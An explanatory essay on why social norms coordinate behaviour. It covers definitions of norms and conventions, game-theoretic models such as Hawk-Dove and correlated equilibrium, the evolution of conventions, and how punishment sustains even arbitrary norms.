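# Why social norms coordinate behaviour: prediction, pattern and coordination in human societies

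## What social norms are and what they are said to do

A social norm is a rule for behaviour in a given situation that enough members of a group follow and demand of one another. Norms cover greetings, gifts, dress, turn-taking, revenge and much else that isn't written into law. Much of the research on norms is about how they get self-interested people to cooperate. Another line of thought emphasises that people who share norms can predict what others, including strangers, will do and adjust their own behaviour to fit.

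Customers in a coffee shop line up, and someone who walks straight to the counter gets a look or a remark. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), a paper on what a robot would need in order to follow human norms, compares lining up with taking milk, which is also common. Nobody demands that other customers take milk, so taking it is a widespread preference, while lining up is a norm.

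Habits differ from norms in much the same way. To tell them apart, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri asks in *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) whether people would carry on if others stopped. People put up umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do. Queueing depends on others doing it too, because a customer who waits her turn while everyone else pushes towards the counter does not get served.

A convention, too, is a regularity people follow because others do, where another would have served about as well, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate (David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969). *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri 2014) distinguishes conventions from norms by who loses when one person departs from them. Someone who bows where everybody else shakes hands looks odd, but this barely affects anyone else. Someone who jumps a queue makes everybody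 behind her wait longer. So norms, unlike most conventions, attract sanctions, which are any responses that encourage or discourage behaviour, from a frown or gossip to expulsion.

Norms differ from laws, which the state lays down explicitly, with formal penalties. Norms are often unspoken and informally enforced, and usually nobody can say when they began.

Customs, conventions, norms and laws overlap. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, point out that driving on the wrong side of the road is a failure to coordinate and that most people also consider it reckless. It breaks a convention, a norm and a law at once. Practices can also change category, and Bicchieri gives the example of the white wedding dress, which has moved between custom and norm.

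### Two definitions and where they part

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. This is a slightly more formal version of the definition at the head of this section.

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) defines social norms in terms of what individuals believe and prefer. On this account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough other people follow the rule in situations of this kind. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that others think one ought to follow the rule and may sanction one for not doing so. Because a normative expectation is a belief about other people's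 beliefs, it can differ from a person's own opinion. A customer may find queues absurd and still join the end of one because she thinks the others think she should.

The two definitions differ on whether a rule that nobody follows can be a norm. Malle and colleagues require that people actually follow the rule, whereas Bicchieri requires only that enough people would follow it if their expectations were met. Her example is the Ik, a starving population of hunter-gatherers. Colin Turnbull's 1972 study described Ik who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could put them in debt by helping, and who hunted alone and furtively to avoid having to share. A norm of reciprocity shaped their behaviour because they were trying to avoid its obligations, even though hardly anyone could be seen complying with it. The case is awkward for anyone interested in prediction, because an outsider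 who knew the norm and expected to see gifts and help would have predicted the Ik's behaviour badly. An outsider who also knew how hungry they were might have predicted it rather well.

Sanctions are the other point of dispute. Malle and colleagues leave them out of the definition because a community might keep a norm going without ever having to punish anyone. In 2006 Bicchieri treated the prospect of sanctions as one of two alternative reasons to conform. Some people conform because they accept that others' expectations are legitimate, and some only because they may be sanctioned if they don't. In 2014 she wrote "may sanction" into the normative expectation itself, but added that the sanction can be internal, a felt obligation. Robert Axelrod and James Coleman went much further and more or less identified a norm with a pattern of behaviour plus punishment for deviating from it.

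The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) collects the objections to that last view. People often comply when they are anonymous and nobody could catch them. Anthropologists have described norms that carry no sanctions. And if avoiding a penalty were the whole motive, other people's behaviour would not matter, but it plainly does. This third objection seems the strongest, because a person who cares only about penalties needs to predict only what the punisher will do. It is probably best to treat sanctions as something that usually supports norms, not as part of their definition. Whether norms can last without sanctions is then an empirical question.

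### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Bicchieri also reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests partly conflict. Comparing two small games helps explain why.

In a coordination problem, each person's best choice depends on what the others do, and more than one combination of choices works. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, meet on a narrow road, and each can keep to their own left or right. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

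| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the top left cell, Ann would fall from 1 to 0 if she alone switched to the right, and so would Ben if he alone switched. A combination of actions is called a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if nobody can gain by changing only their own action. The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium, but the two cells with zeros are not, since either driver would gain by switching. The two equilibria have equal payoffs, so Ann only needs a correct belief about which side Ben will choose. Sweden's traffic switched smoothly from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, and Bicchieri's explanation is that nobody wanted to stay on the left once they expected everyone else to be on the right.

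In a social dilemma each person gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the sums of money that Bicchieri uses:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and Ben is in the same position, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect (the bottom right cell), although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating to the 1 they get there. An accurate forecast doesn't help here, because Ann would get more by defecting even if she were certain that Ben would cooperate.

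Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes the game. Suppose that anyone who defects on a cooperator now loses 2, through reproach from others or guilt. Defecting on a cooperative Ben then brings Ann 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 she gets by cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one too, because cooperating alone still brings 0. The dilemma has become a coordination problem with a good solution and a poor one, and Ann's best act depends, as it did on the road, on what she expects Ben to do. If this is right, people need to predict one another even when following norms that restrain selfishness, not just those for traffic and table manners.

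Payoffs do not always show whether a convention has become a norm. Bicchieri imagines two people who must share a signalling code, Red or Blue, but prefer different ones. They settle on Red and then agree on a fine for lapses. For Bicchieri, whether their convention has become a norm depends on why they stick to Red. A payoff table that includes the fine cannot show whether a player does so to be understood or to avoid the fine. The case is less puzzling under the broader definition of Malle and colleagues, because a convention is also a norm if people in a community follow it and demand it of one another.

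### Prediction, pattern and coordination

Writers on norms credit them with three effects that are easy to run together.

Norms are said to help people predict what others will do. Hawkins and colleagues write that norms and conventions supply "stable expectations for navigating our social world", much as experience with objects teaches people how objects behave. On Bicchieri's account, following a norm already involves a forecast, since whoever follows it expects others to do the same. This expectation leads people to conform, which in turn confirms the expectation. Norm followers therefore make forecasts almost by definition. The substantive claim is that these forecasts are mostly right, that they extend to strangers, and that a good deal depends on them.

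Pattern means that norms make behaviour regular and tie it to recognisable situations, so that a newcomer can learn it from few examples. Bicchieri describes norms as default rules stored in memory that features of a situation call up, often without deliberation. Malle and colleagues have some early evidence of how close the tie to situations is. They asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. Within a scene, agreement was 94% for the most common norm but had dropped to 21% by the eighth, so a scene seems to have a few rules that nearly everyone would name and many others that fewer people would. These figures describe what people say and do not show that anyone learns the rules quickly. They may even be evidence against quick learning, because a rule that belongs to a single scene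 is easy to recognise there, but knowing how to behave in a library is then not much use in a board room.

Coordination means that people's acts fit together, though the acts can differ, as when a customer waits while a barista serves. Hawkins and colleagues stress that people's expectations have to match.

A traveller in an unfamiliar city shows how pattern, prediction and coordination connect. She walks into a café and sees three people standing in a row before the counter. A fourth comes in and joins the end. Because people in this city always line up at counters, she can work out the rule from this little evidence. If they sometimes queued, sometimes shouted and sometimes let the oldest go first, she could infer almost nothing from four people in a row. Knowing the rule, she can predict that the man ahead of her will order before her and that whoever comes in after her will not push past.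 So she takes her place at the end and reads the menu, the barista looks to the head of the line, and six people who have never met complete a small transaction without discussing how to do it.

Each effect can also occur without the others, so each needs separate evidence. People using umbrellas in the rain form a pattern that anyone can learn and predict, but they don't need to coordinate with each other. An old friend's behaviour may be easy to predict without a norm. Hawkins and colleagues note that pedestrians who meet on a pavement often improvise how to pass each other, while drivers keep strictly to one side of the road. They suggest that strong norms arise only where improvising each time would be too slow or too burdensome. If so, we should not expect a norm in every situation where people need to coordinate.

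### What it means to call an effect a function

A line outside a bakery lets customers foresee the order in which they will be served, reduces quarrels, and leads passers-by to conclude that the bread must be good. These useful effects are functions of the norm, in the sense used here, only if they help explain why it exists or lasts. Presumably nobody queues in order to advertise the bakery, so that effect is probably not a function. The claim that queues persist partly because they help people predict one another is therefore much stronger than the claim that they have this effect, and it requires some way for the effect to feed back into queuing.

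The benefit of a pure convention gives each person a direct reason to follow it. A driver keeps to the usual side of the road because doing what other drivers do gets her home. The connection is less direct for norms of cooperation, because they benefit the group but individuals are tempted to break them. Bicchieri uses the example of reciprocity. Markets depend on trust, which depends on reciprocity, but people return favours because doing so benefits them in the long run, not because it supports markets. She concludes that a norm's social function cannot explain its origin, but can help explain its stability if the people who follow the norm share a belief that it is valuable.

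That proviso may be too strict. The Cultural Evolution Society's teaching text *Coordination and norms* models people who tend to copy whoever is doing better, occasionally including members of other groups. A beneficial norm can spread between groups this way without anyone understanding why it is beneficial. Bicchieri herself warns against confusing an observer's view of a practice with the participants' reasons for it, so asking people why they are queueing would not settle what queueing is for.

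The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to functional accounts of norms in general because one can invent a purpose for any norm after the fact, and many harmful or wasteful norms survive. Some theorists also propose functions other than prediction. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Coleman held that norms solve collective problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues argued in 2013 that norms serve to make people accountable to one another, which may or may not lead to coordination.

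The coffee queue doesn't help us choose between these accounts, because it restrains the pushy, gives people grounds for complaint and makes the next few minutes predictable. Rules whose content seems to benefit nobody are more informative. According to the same teaching text, male economists tend to wear ties at academic conferences and male anthropologists hardly ever do. The tie has no direct benefit, but a stranger can use it to guess which other, less visible customs its wearer is likely to follow. A rule like that is hard to explain as a curb on selfishness.

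## How conventions solve coordination problems: the formal models

A tie works as a clue only because people happen to have settled on ties, and a hat would have worked as well. The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to imagine that they had to meet a friend in New York on a certain day but couldn't arrange a time or place. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

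When two people must choose the same time and place to meet, the payoffs cannot explain which they choose, because any time and place would do as long as both picked it. Schelling's explanation was that some options stand out, and that each person can expect the other to notice the same ones. He called such an option a focal point, while philosophers usually call it salient. For example, when two people must each write down "heads" or "tails" and win only if they match, both words offer the same payoffs, yet most people write "heads" and so match more often than they would by chance. Schelling concluded that a theory of good play should take into account what makes an option stand out, since players who ignore this do worse.

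### Precedent and expectation

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a theory of practices that last. One of his examples came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system at one time cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people then rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call did not resume. By convention, the original caller rang back while the other person waited.

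Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* describes Lewis's account of how such a practice sustains itself. Suppose Ben has rung Ann and the line goes dead. Ann remembers that in earlier cases the caller rang back and the call resumed. That past success makes one solution stand out, so for Lewis precedent is a form of salience. Ann has no strong reason to do anything else, so she is inclined to wait. She then considers that Ben has been through similar calls and probably remembers them the same way. He is therefore probably inclined to ring, which gives her a better reason to wait. She can also consider what he expects her to expect, and each further step supports the same conclusion. Ben rings back, which gives them both another precedent.

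It matters that Ann and the other person see the same pattern in their past calls. No dropped call is exactly like the last, so Ann has to follow an analogy, and past calls support any number of them. For example, every call so far also fits the rule that the caller rings back until today and the other person does so from tomorrow. Lewis answered that people ignore most analogies as artificial and tend to notice the same natural ones.

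Sugden shows that even choosing between two sensible analogies can be difficult. A newcomer to Oberlin has made four calls that were cut off, and each time she rang back successfully. She could conclude "I ring back" or "the caller rings back". Both rules fit her experience, but they imply opposite actions the first time a call she receives is cut off. Sugden thinks she should prefer "the caller rings back", even if the other rule comes to mind more readily, because a whole town is unlikely to share a rule about her in particular. So a convention helps a stranger predict behaviour only if she can work out which features of the situation other people are using.

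The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's strict definition. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. If all but one conform, everyone must prefer that the last person conform too. Drivers have this preference, since a single car on the wrong side endangers them all. There must also be another regularity that would have worked in the same way. All of this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis eventually relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

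### Two hunters and a carcass

Many norms govern situations where people's interests conflict more than they do on the road. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit sorted norms by the problem they solve. Coordination norms pick one solution where several would do, as in Oberlin. Dilemma norms discourage defection in social dilemmas. Norms of partiality protect an arrangement that favours one party over another, such as the distribution of property. The same rule can serve more than one of these purposes, as a small model of ownership shows.

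Two hunters find a carcass worth 4. Each can fight or yield. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes all 4. If both yield, they get 2 each. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the 4 or losing 6 through injury, so each averages (4 − 6)/2 = −1. Biologists use this model, the Hawk-Dove game, for contests between animals, and Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, applies it to human property.

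Suppose that the hunters have no rule and nothing to tell them apart. If everyone yielded, a fighter would collect 4 every time, so fighting would spread. If everyone fought, yielding would pay better, since 0 beats −1. The population settles where the two do equally well. Let *a* be the chance that an opponent fights:

- Fighting pays −1 × *a* + 4 × (1 − *a*) = 4 − 5*a*.
- Yielding pays 0 × *a* + 2 × (1 − *a*) = 2 − 2*a*.

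Fighting and holding back have the same expected payoff, 2/3, when *a* is 2/3. On average, out of every nine meetings, both hunters fight in four, both hold back in one, and one takes the carcass while the other leaves in the remaining four. Fighting destroys most of the carcass's value of 4, leaving the two hunters an average of 4/3 between them.

These hunters may know each other's habits perfectly well. They all know that people fight two times out of three, but not whether the person opposite will fight this time.

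Now suppose both hunters can see who got there first and follow the rule "whoever was there first keeps it". The first to arrive fights if challenged, and the latecomer yields. Each hunter is first half the time, so each averages (4 + 0)/2 = 2, three times as much as before, and nobody gets hurt. The table gives a hunter's average payoff against three kinds of opponent.

| | Opponent always fights | Opponent always yields | Opponent follows the rule |
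|---|---|---|---|
| **Always fight** | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| **Always yield** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Follow the rule** | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

The right-hand column shows that the rule is stable. Against people who follow it, a hunter averages 2 if she follows it too, and less if she always fights or always yields. If she always fights, she gets 4 when she is first but −1 when she is second, because the other hunter fights back, so she averages 1.5. If she always yields, she gets half the carcass, worth 2, when she is first, because the latecomer yields too, and nothing when she is second, so she averages 1.

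A stable rule need not be fair. A slow hunter who arrives first only one time in ten averages 0.4 under the rule, less than the 2/3 she could expect without it. Yet she cannot gain by breaking it alone, because whenever she arrives second her opponent will fight, and she does better to yield than to fight back. In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, the rule is a coordination norm, because it prevents fights that nobody wants, but it is also a norm of partiality that favours faster hunters.

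### The norm as choreographer

In the original game, a hunter could only fight or yield. The ownership rule becomes possible once the players can base that choice on something they both observe. Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974 and called it correlated equilibrium. Each person chooses how to act based on a signal, and nobody gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the benefit of a shared signal with two people who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they end up apart. In the fair equilibrium without a signal, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they meet only four times in nine and each averages 2/3. If they let a single coin decide, they always meet and each averages 1.5. They have to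 share the coin, because two separate coins would leave them apart half the time.

Gintis argues that most social norms work like the shared coin. He compares a norm to a choreographer, who directs each dancer's moves without dancing. Traffic lights at a busy crossing show "Go" to drivers on one road exactly when they show "Stop" to drivers on the other. Without the lights, the only equilibrium may be for drivers on both roads to stop. Different light timings would produce different traffic, so one simple game can support many social arrangements.

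He rests the argument on a theorem that Aumann published in 1987. If each player always does what is best given what they know, and they all start from the same beliefs about how likely each possible situation is (a common prior), then their behaviour together forms a correlated equilibrium. What a player knows in a given situation serves as that player's signal, and the act they choose serves as the instruction. Because that act is already the best one given what they know, no player would gain by disobeying, either in a particular situation or on average.

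The common prior is a large assumption. Gintis attributes it to a shared culture and accepts that the analysis fails where people fundamentally disagree about how their society works. But this assumes much of what we wanted to explain, because people who already agree about what tends to happen, and when, have most of what they need to predict one another.

Guala and Hindriks (2014) point out in *A Unified Social Ontology* that signals cannot produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the signal. Something has to change the payoffs, as reproach and guilt did in Bicchieri's example.

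Private temptations can lead someone to break the rule even in the carcass example. Suppose that the latecomer is starving and the meat is worth 10 to her, though nobody else can tell. Fighting now gives her (10 − 6)/2 = 2 on average and yielding gives her 0, so she fights. Gintis solves this by assuming that people are somewhat committed to following norms even when they lose by it. If breaking the rule would bother her by more than 2, she yields. He applies the same reasoning to police officers who might take a bribe instead of reporting a crime. They stay honest if the reward for reporting, plus the strength of their attachment to honesty, exceeds what they lose by reporting.

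### How a group arrives at a convention

None of this explains how hunters who fight at random could come to respect whoever was there first. Sugden describes one way this could happen, again using dropped calls. People who ignore who made the original call end up ringing back half the time, and about half of the calls resume. Once people notice who called and who was called, this state becomes unstable. If callers happen to ring back slightly more often, the others do better by waiting, which gives callers still more reason to ring, until callers always ring and the others always wait. If the people called had happened to ring back slightly more often instead, the opposite convention would have emerged.

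Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved that people can learn to coordinate in this way without common knowledge and with only a little rationality. In his model, different players meet over and over. Each has partial information about what others did in the past and usually chooses the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarises what happens if nobody makes mistakes. If each player looks at a small enough part of the remembered past, play in a broad class of games almost surely ends in a convention, a state in which people have played the same equilibrium for as long as anybody can remember.

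Groups of identical people can settle on different conventions. Suppose that in two villages, each driver recalls five recent encounters and keeps to whichever side was more common. At first people choose at random. If the first few in one village happen to keep left, the next drivers mostly recall people keeping left and do the same, and soon nobody remembers anything else. In the other village, the same process may lead everyone to keep right. After that, a switch is unlikely, because three mistakes must happen close together before even one driver recalls more people on the other side than on the usual one. If drivers make a mistake one time in a hundred, the chance that three particular drivers all do so is one in a million.

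Given enough time, though, mistakes will overturn any convention. Young showed that when mistakes are very rare, a population typically spends almost all of its time in the convention that is hardest to upset, which need not be the one people like best. Binmore's *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008) gives payoffs for a joint hunt in which each hunter gets 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they split up, the one hunting hares gets 4 and the one hunting stag gets 0. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter will do the same with a probability above 2/3. For hunters who recall ten past cases, four mistakes are enough to end stag hunting, but it takes seven to start it. If hunters make one mistake in a hundred choices, a switch from stag to hares is roughly a million times as likely as a switch from hares to stag. In the long run the group mostly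 hunts hares, although everyone would prefer to hunt stag.

This result assumes that people make mistakes independently of one another. *Coalitional stochastic stability* argues that this assumption can be unrealistic where people can act as a group, and two hunters could presumably agree to go after the stag. Binmore doubts that talking would be enough. A hunter gains if her partner goes after the stag, whatever she plans to do herself, so he can't infer her plans from her promise. Swedish drivers did switch together in 1967, but the government had set the date and no driver had anything to gain by misleading the others.

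The models also take for granted that people notice the same patterns. Brian Skyrms, who studied how signals acquire meanings, held that chance, not salience, decides which signalling system emerges. Sugden disagrees, because people might condition their behaviour on so many cues that an accidental pattern could disappear before anyone spotted it. He imagines a month in which 90 per cent of Oberlin's dropped calls follow a strange rule, with callers ringing back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays and the other person ringing back on the remaining days. Hardly anybody would notice this pattern, so it would be unlikely to grow into a convention. Young's drivers face a similar problem, since they have to agree on which past encounters resemble the present one.

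If Sugden is right, conventions tend to be easy to recognise from the start, because people can settle only into patterns they notice. That supports the idea that norms make behaviour easy to learn. But the argument depends on facts about human attention that are not part of the models, and Guala and Hindriks accept that these have to come from history, psychology and biology rather than game theory.

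### Do conventions require common knowledge?

Binmore thinks Lewis was wrong to require common knowledge for a convention. In the standard theory of knowledge, a fact can become common knowledge only through a public event, one that cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. Eye contact between two people is such an event, but large societies hardly ever have one, even though they have conventions such as languages and money.

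A puzzle about two generals shows how hard it is to achieve common knowledge. The generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes an attack. The other confirms, but cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived, so the first has to confirm the confirmation, and no number of messages is ever enough to make the plan common knowledge. In 1989 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a version in which two players' computers confirm every email automatically, and found that no convention would let the players coordinate every time. This seemed to support Lewis. Binmore and Larry Samuelson later showed that the result depends on the automatic replies. If the players can choose whether to reply, they can coordinate after any number of messages, including one proposal and one "OK", as friends do when they arrange by text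 to meet for coffee.

Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, defend Lewis by arguing that he used "common knowledge" differently from later game theorists. On their reading, he was describing how people reason about one another's reasoning. Ann would not have to complete an endless series of thoughts about Ben, as long as each step she did take led to the same conclusion. Other scholars think the difference is smaller, but the weaker requirement is much more plausible for ordinary telephone users.

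### Why conventions feel binding

A driver can explain keeping left by pointing out that everyone else does, but that kind of explanation doesn't account for why people would think it wrong for a latecomer to seize a carcass that someone else reached first. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms. On his account, a person ought to conform because others expect and want her to, and because conforming suits her too. People who see her fail to conform will reproach or distrust her.

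The ownership rule is a good test of this argument because it does not meet Lewis's definition of a convention. A hunter who follows the rule averages 2 against others who follow it but 3 against people who always yield, so she would rather they all yielded. Lewis's argument still applies to the latecomer, who does better by yielding and whose opponent wants him to yield. It does not imply that the first hunter ought to fight for the meat, since the latecomer would rather she didn't. This is roughly how people think about property, which Guala and Hindriks describe as a permission for the owner combined with a prohibition on everyone else.

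The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied to Lewis that a shared tendency is not enough to make a convention, because people could follow one of his conventions without anyone regarding it as binding. In her view, a convention exists when people jointly accept a principle, and this acceptance binds them. She also argued that a convention can survive widespread neglect, as when a social circle still has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner but few people send them. Lewis's definition excludes that case. *Institutions and their strength* offers a way to describe it, as a weak institution whose rule persists although people do not regularly follow it.

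Guala and Hindriks try to combine the view of conventions as equilibria with the view of them as rules. In their fable, two cattle-herding peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, graze on opposite banks of a river. When the river dries up, nothing prevents the cattle from crossing, but both peoples still treat the riverbed as a border. An outside observer sees an equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour, while a Nuer herder sees a rule to graze north of the riverbed and not south of it.

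Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, define institutions as rules in equilibrium, because neither a written rule nor a stable pattern of behaviour is enough on its own. A French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers stayed on the books long after people had forgotten it. Male speckled wood butterflies do show a stable pattern when they compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, since the one that arrived first nearly always keeps its place. In effect they follow the rule that the first occupant owns the patch, but they cannot follow any other, whereas people can put a rule into words and invent a new one.

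This explains how the same norm can be both a pattern and an instruction, but it does less to explain obligation. Guala and Hindriks represent obligation as a lower payoff for breaking the rule. The reduction might come from guilt, other people's resentment or punishment, and they deliberately leave its source open. That makes the model more general, but it doesn't explain why people feel bound. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) surveys such theories, including Gintis's and Bicchieri's, and concludes that traditional rational choice theory cannot in principle fully explain why norms motivate people.

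### Possibility, stability and history

The calculation would be the same if the carcass went to whoever arrived second. Hindriks and Guala note that biologists know of a few species in which the newcomer does win. The model proves that self-interested hunters could follow a rule of first possession without a contract or a police force, and that none of them would gain by abandoning it alone. It does not show that any human group came to respect first possession in this way, or why a group would prefer it to the reverse. The payoffs would be the same if people had copied the rule from their neighbours or a strong family had imposed it. Gintis concedes that game theory cannot at present explain the collective action and individual heroism involved in moving from one norm to another.

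## How enforcement sustains norms, including arbitrary ones

A latecomer who leaves a carcass to the hunter who reached it first is acting in his own interest, since the other hunter would fight for it. Many norms require more than self-interested behaviour, such as spending a day repairing a shared ditch or returning a favour one could get away with forgetting. Much evolutionary research treats these norms as the central case. On that view, norms exist mainly to stop free-riding (enjoying what a group produces without contributing to it), and making people easier to predict is a by-product.

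*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two explanations of how humans overcame free-riding. In the first, people have a general ability to learn arbitrary norms, and some groups happen to have norms that sustain cooperation. These norms spread by cultural group selection, because groups with them grow, survive or attract imitators more than other groups do. In the second, cooperation rests on a specialised psychology that all humans share, so local norms would presumably matter less.

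### From free-riding to coordination

Bicchieri's example showed that reproach can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, so the free-riding view and the prediction view are closer than they sound. A variant with different payoffs shows how much people then need to predict. Suppose that two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and someone who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The group then fines anyone who defects on a cooperator 3, which cuts the 5 to 2:

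| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Bicchieri's example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. If Ben cooperates with probability *x*, Ann expects 3*x* from cooperating and 2*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x* from defecting, so she should cooperate only if *x* is above 1/2. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, analyse games of this type when people imitate whoever is doing better. With Ann and Ben's payoffs, everyone ends up cooperating if more than half the population cooperates at the start, and everyone ends up defecting if fewer than half do. Helbing and Johansson likewise conclude that, under group pressure, getting people to cooperate can become a matter of coordination.

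A heavier fine makes cooperation easier to start. With a fine of 5, it can take hold if a quarter of the population cooperates, and with a fine of 11, a tenth is enough. But Ann has to guess what Ben will do only because the group doesn't fine people who defect on defectors. If it did, she would do better to cooperate whatever he did (she would get 3 rather than 2 if he cooperated, and 0 rather than −2 if he defected). She would still need to know whether the group would really collect the fine.

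A norm may also be useful in more than one game. The 2022 paper *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* models people who face both a social dilemma and a second game, which may be a contest like the one over the carcass. In the model, a moral norm that promotes cooperation in the dilemma can evolve because it also helps people settle who does what in the second game. If human norms arose this way, norms against free-riding would exist partly because they help people coordinate.

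### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that someone who punishes defectors benefits the whole group, including cooperators who leave the punishing to others. This is usually called the second-order free-rider problem. The group could punish those who fail to punish, but then someone has to do that too, and the same problem arises again at each further level.

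Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, studied a strategy they called moralistic: obey the rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose all 20 people in a village follow this strategy. Each loses 1 point a month by obeying the rule. They respond to any lapse with a snub, which takes 0.1 points from the person giving it and 0.5 from the person receiving it. A villager who stops obeying the rule saves 1 point and loses 19 × 0.5 = 9.5. When somebody occasionally breaks the rule by mistake, a villager who doesn't snub them saves 0.1 points but receives nearly as many snubs as the offender. Nobody gains by abandoning the strategy alone, and because lapses are rare, villagers lose very little by enforcing the rule.

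The calculation is the same whatever the rule requires. The rule might require everyone to work on the irrigation ditch, which makes the village richer, or to wear a heavy hat in August. With the hat rule, all 20 villagers lose 1 a month and get nothing for it, but none of them can gain by taking the hat off. The phrase "or anything else" in the title refers to this result. Moralistic strategies can stabilise any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group, as long as the punishment is severe enough.

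It is harder to explain how such a village gets started, because a lone moralist among 19 people who ignore the rule has to bear the whole burden of punishing them. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a later model, from 2010, in which Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles addressed this problem. In the model, people signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others signal too, so that they share the burden. The sanction may be no more than gossip or shunning.

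Fieldwork offers some support for this. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* cites field research in which people kept the burden of punishing low by coordinating it. It also cites critics who say that people in small-scale societies rarely take on the burden of third-party punishment, meaning punishment by someone the violation did not harm. However often foragers punish, the model implies that a punisher has to predict whether others will join in, because a villager who snubs an offender alone may just make an enemy.

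### What enforcement leaves unexplained

If punishment can sustain any rule, then punishing people for going bareheaded does not explain why a village has a rule about hats in the first place. The content of its norms must have some other explanation.

Competition between groups may favour useful norms over arbitrary ones. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, notes that once punishment backs a norm, following it is in each person's own interest. Neighbouring groups can therefore keep different norms for a long time, and groups with better norms may grow or attract imitators. People may also be readier to punish some things than others. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports that people punish defecting on a partner, but not merely departing from what most people do. This counts against the idea that people will enforce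 whatever is usual, although choosing whether to cooperate is quite different from following an arbitrary norm, such as one about hats.

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, simulated how selection among norms could produce useful ones. Their simulated people live on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and choose among four jobs. Foragers collect some food, and hunters collect more if enough of their neighbours also hunt. Cleaners remove waste that would otherwise reduce everyone's food, and soldiers stop raids, but neither job produces food. People try jobs out and mostly stick with whichever has worked best for them. Left to themselves, they all become foragers, waste piles up and nobody stops the raids.

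In this model, a norm is a table of payments that sets how much a person in one job gives to or takes from a neighbour in another. Each simulation started with a random table and repeatedly made small changes, keeping those that raised the group's average payoff. With moderate waste and a moderate risk of raids, one simulation ended up with three rules: hunters took up to 2.28 from neighbouring foragers, gave 0.57 to cleaners, and gave 0.42 to soldiers. Under these rules, people who cared only about their own income spread themselves across the jobs the settlement needed. They did better than simulated altruists, who aimed to maximise their neighbours' average payoff, which suggests that good intentions alone were not enough for people to work out which job to take.

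Yaman and colleagues also penalised norms for having many rules, reasoning that children and immigrants find simple norms easier to learn. Separate simulations tended to arrive at similar short lists of rules with the penalty, rather than the variety of long lists they produced without it, which mostly worked about as well. So if norms are easy to learn, pressure from learners may be part of the reason.

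Selection, though, rather than sanctions, made the norms useful. Everyone in the model must sanction according to the table, and the simulation discards any table that lowers the group's payoff. Selection could still fail. In a second game, where herders share a pasture, only 4 of 30 simulations found a norm that kept the grass alive in one of the harder environments, and only 7 of 30 in another.

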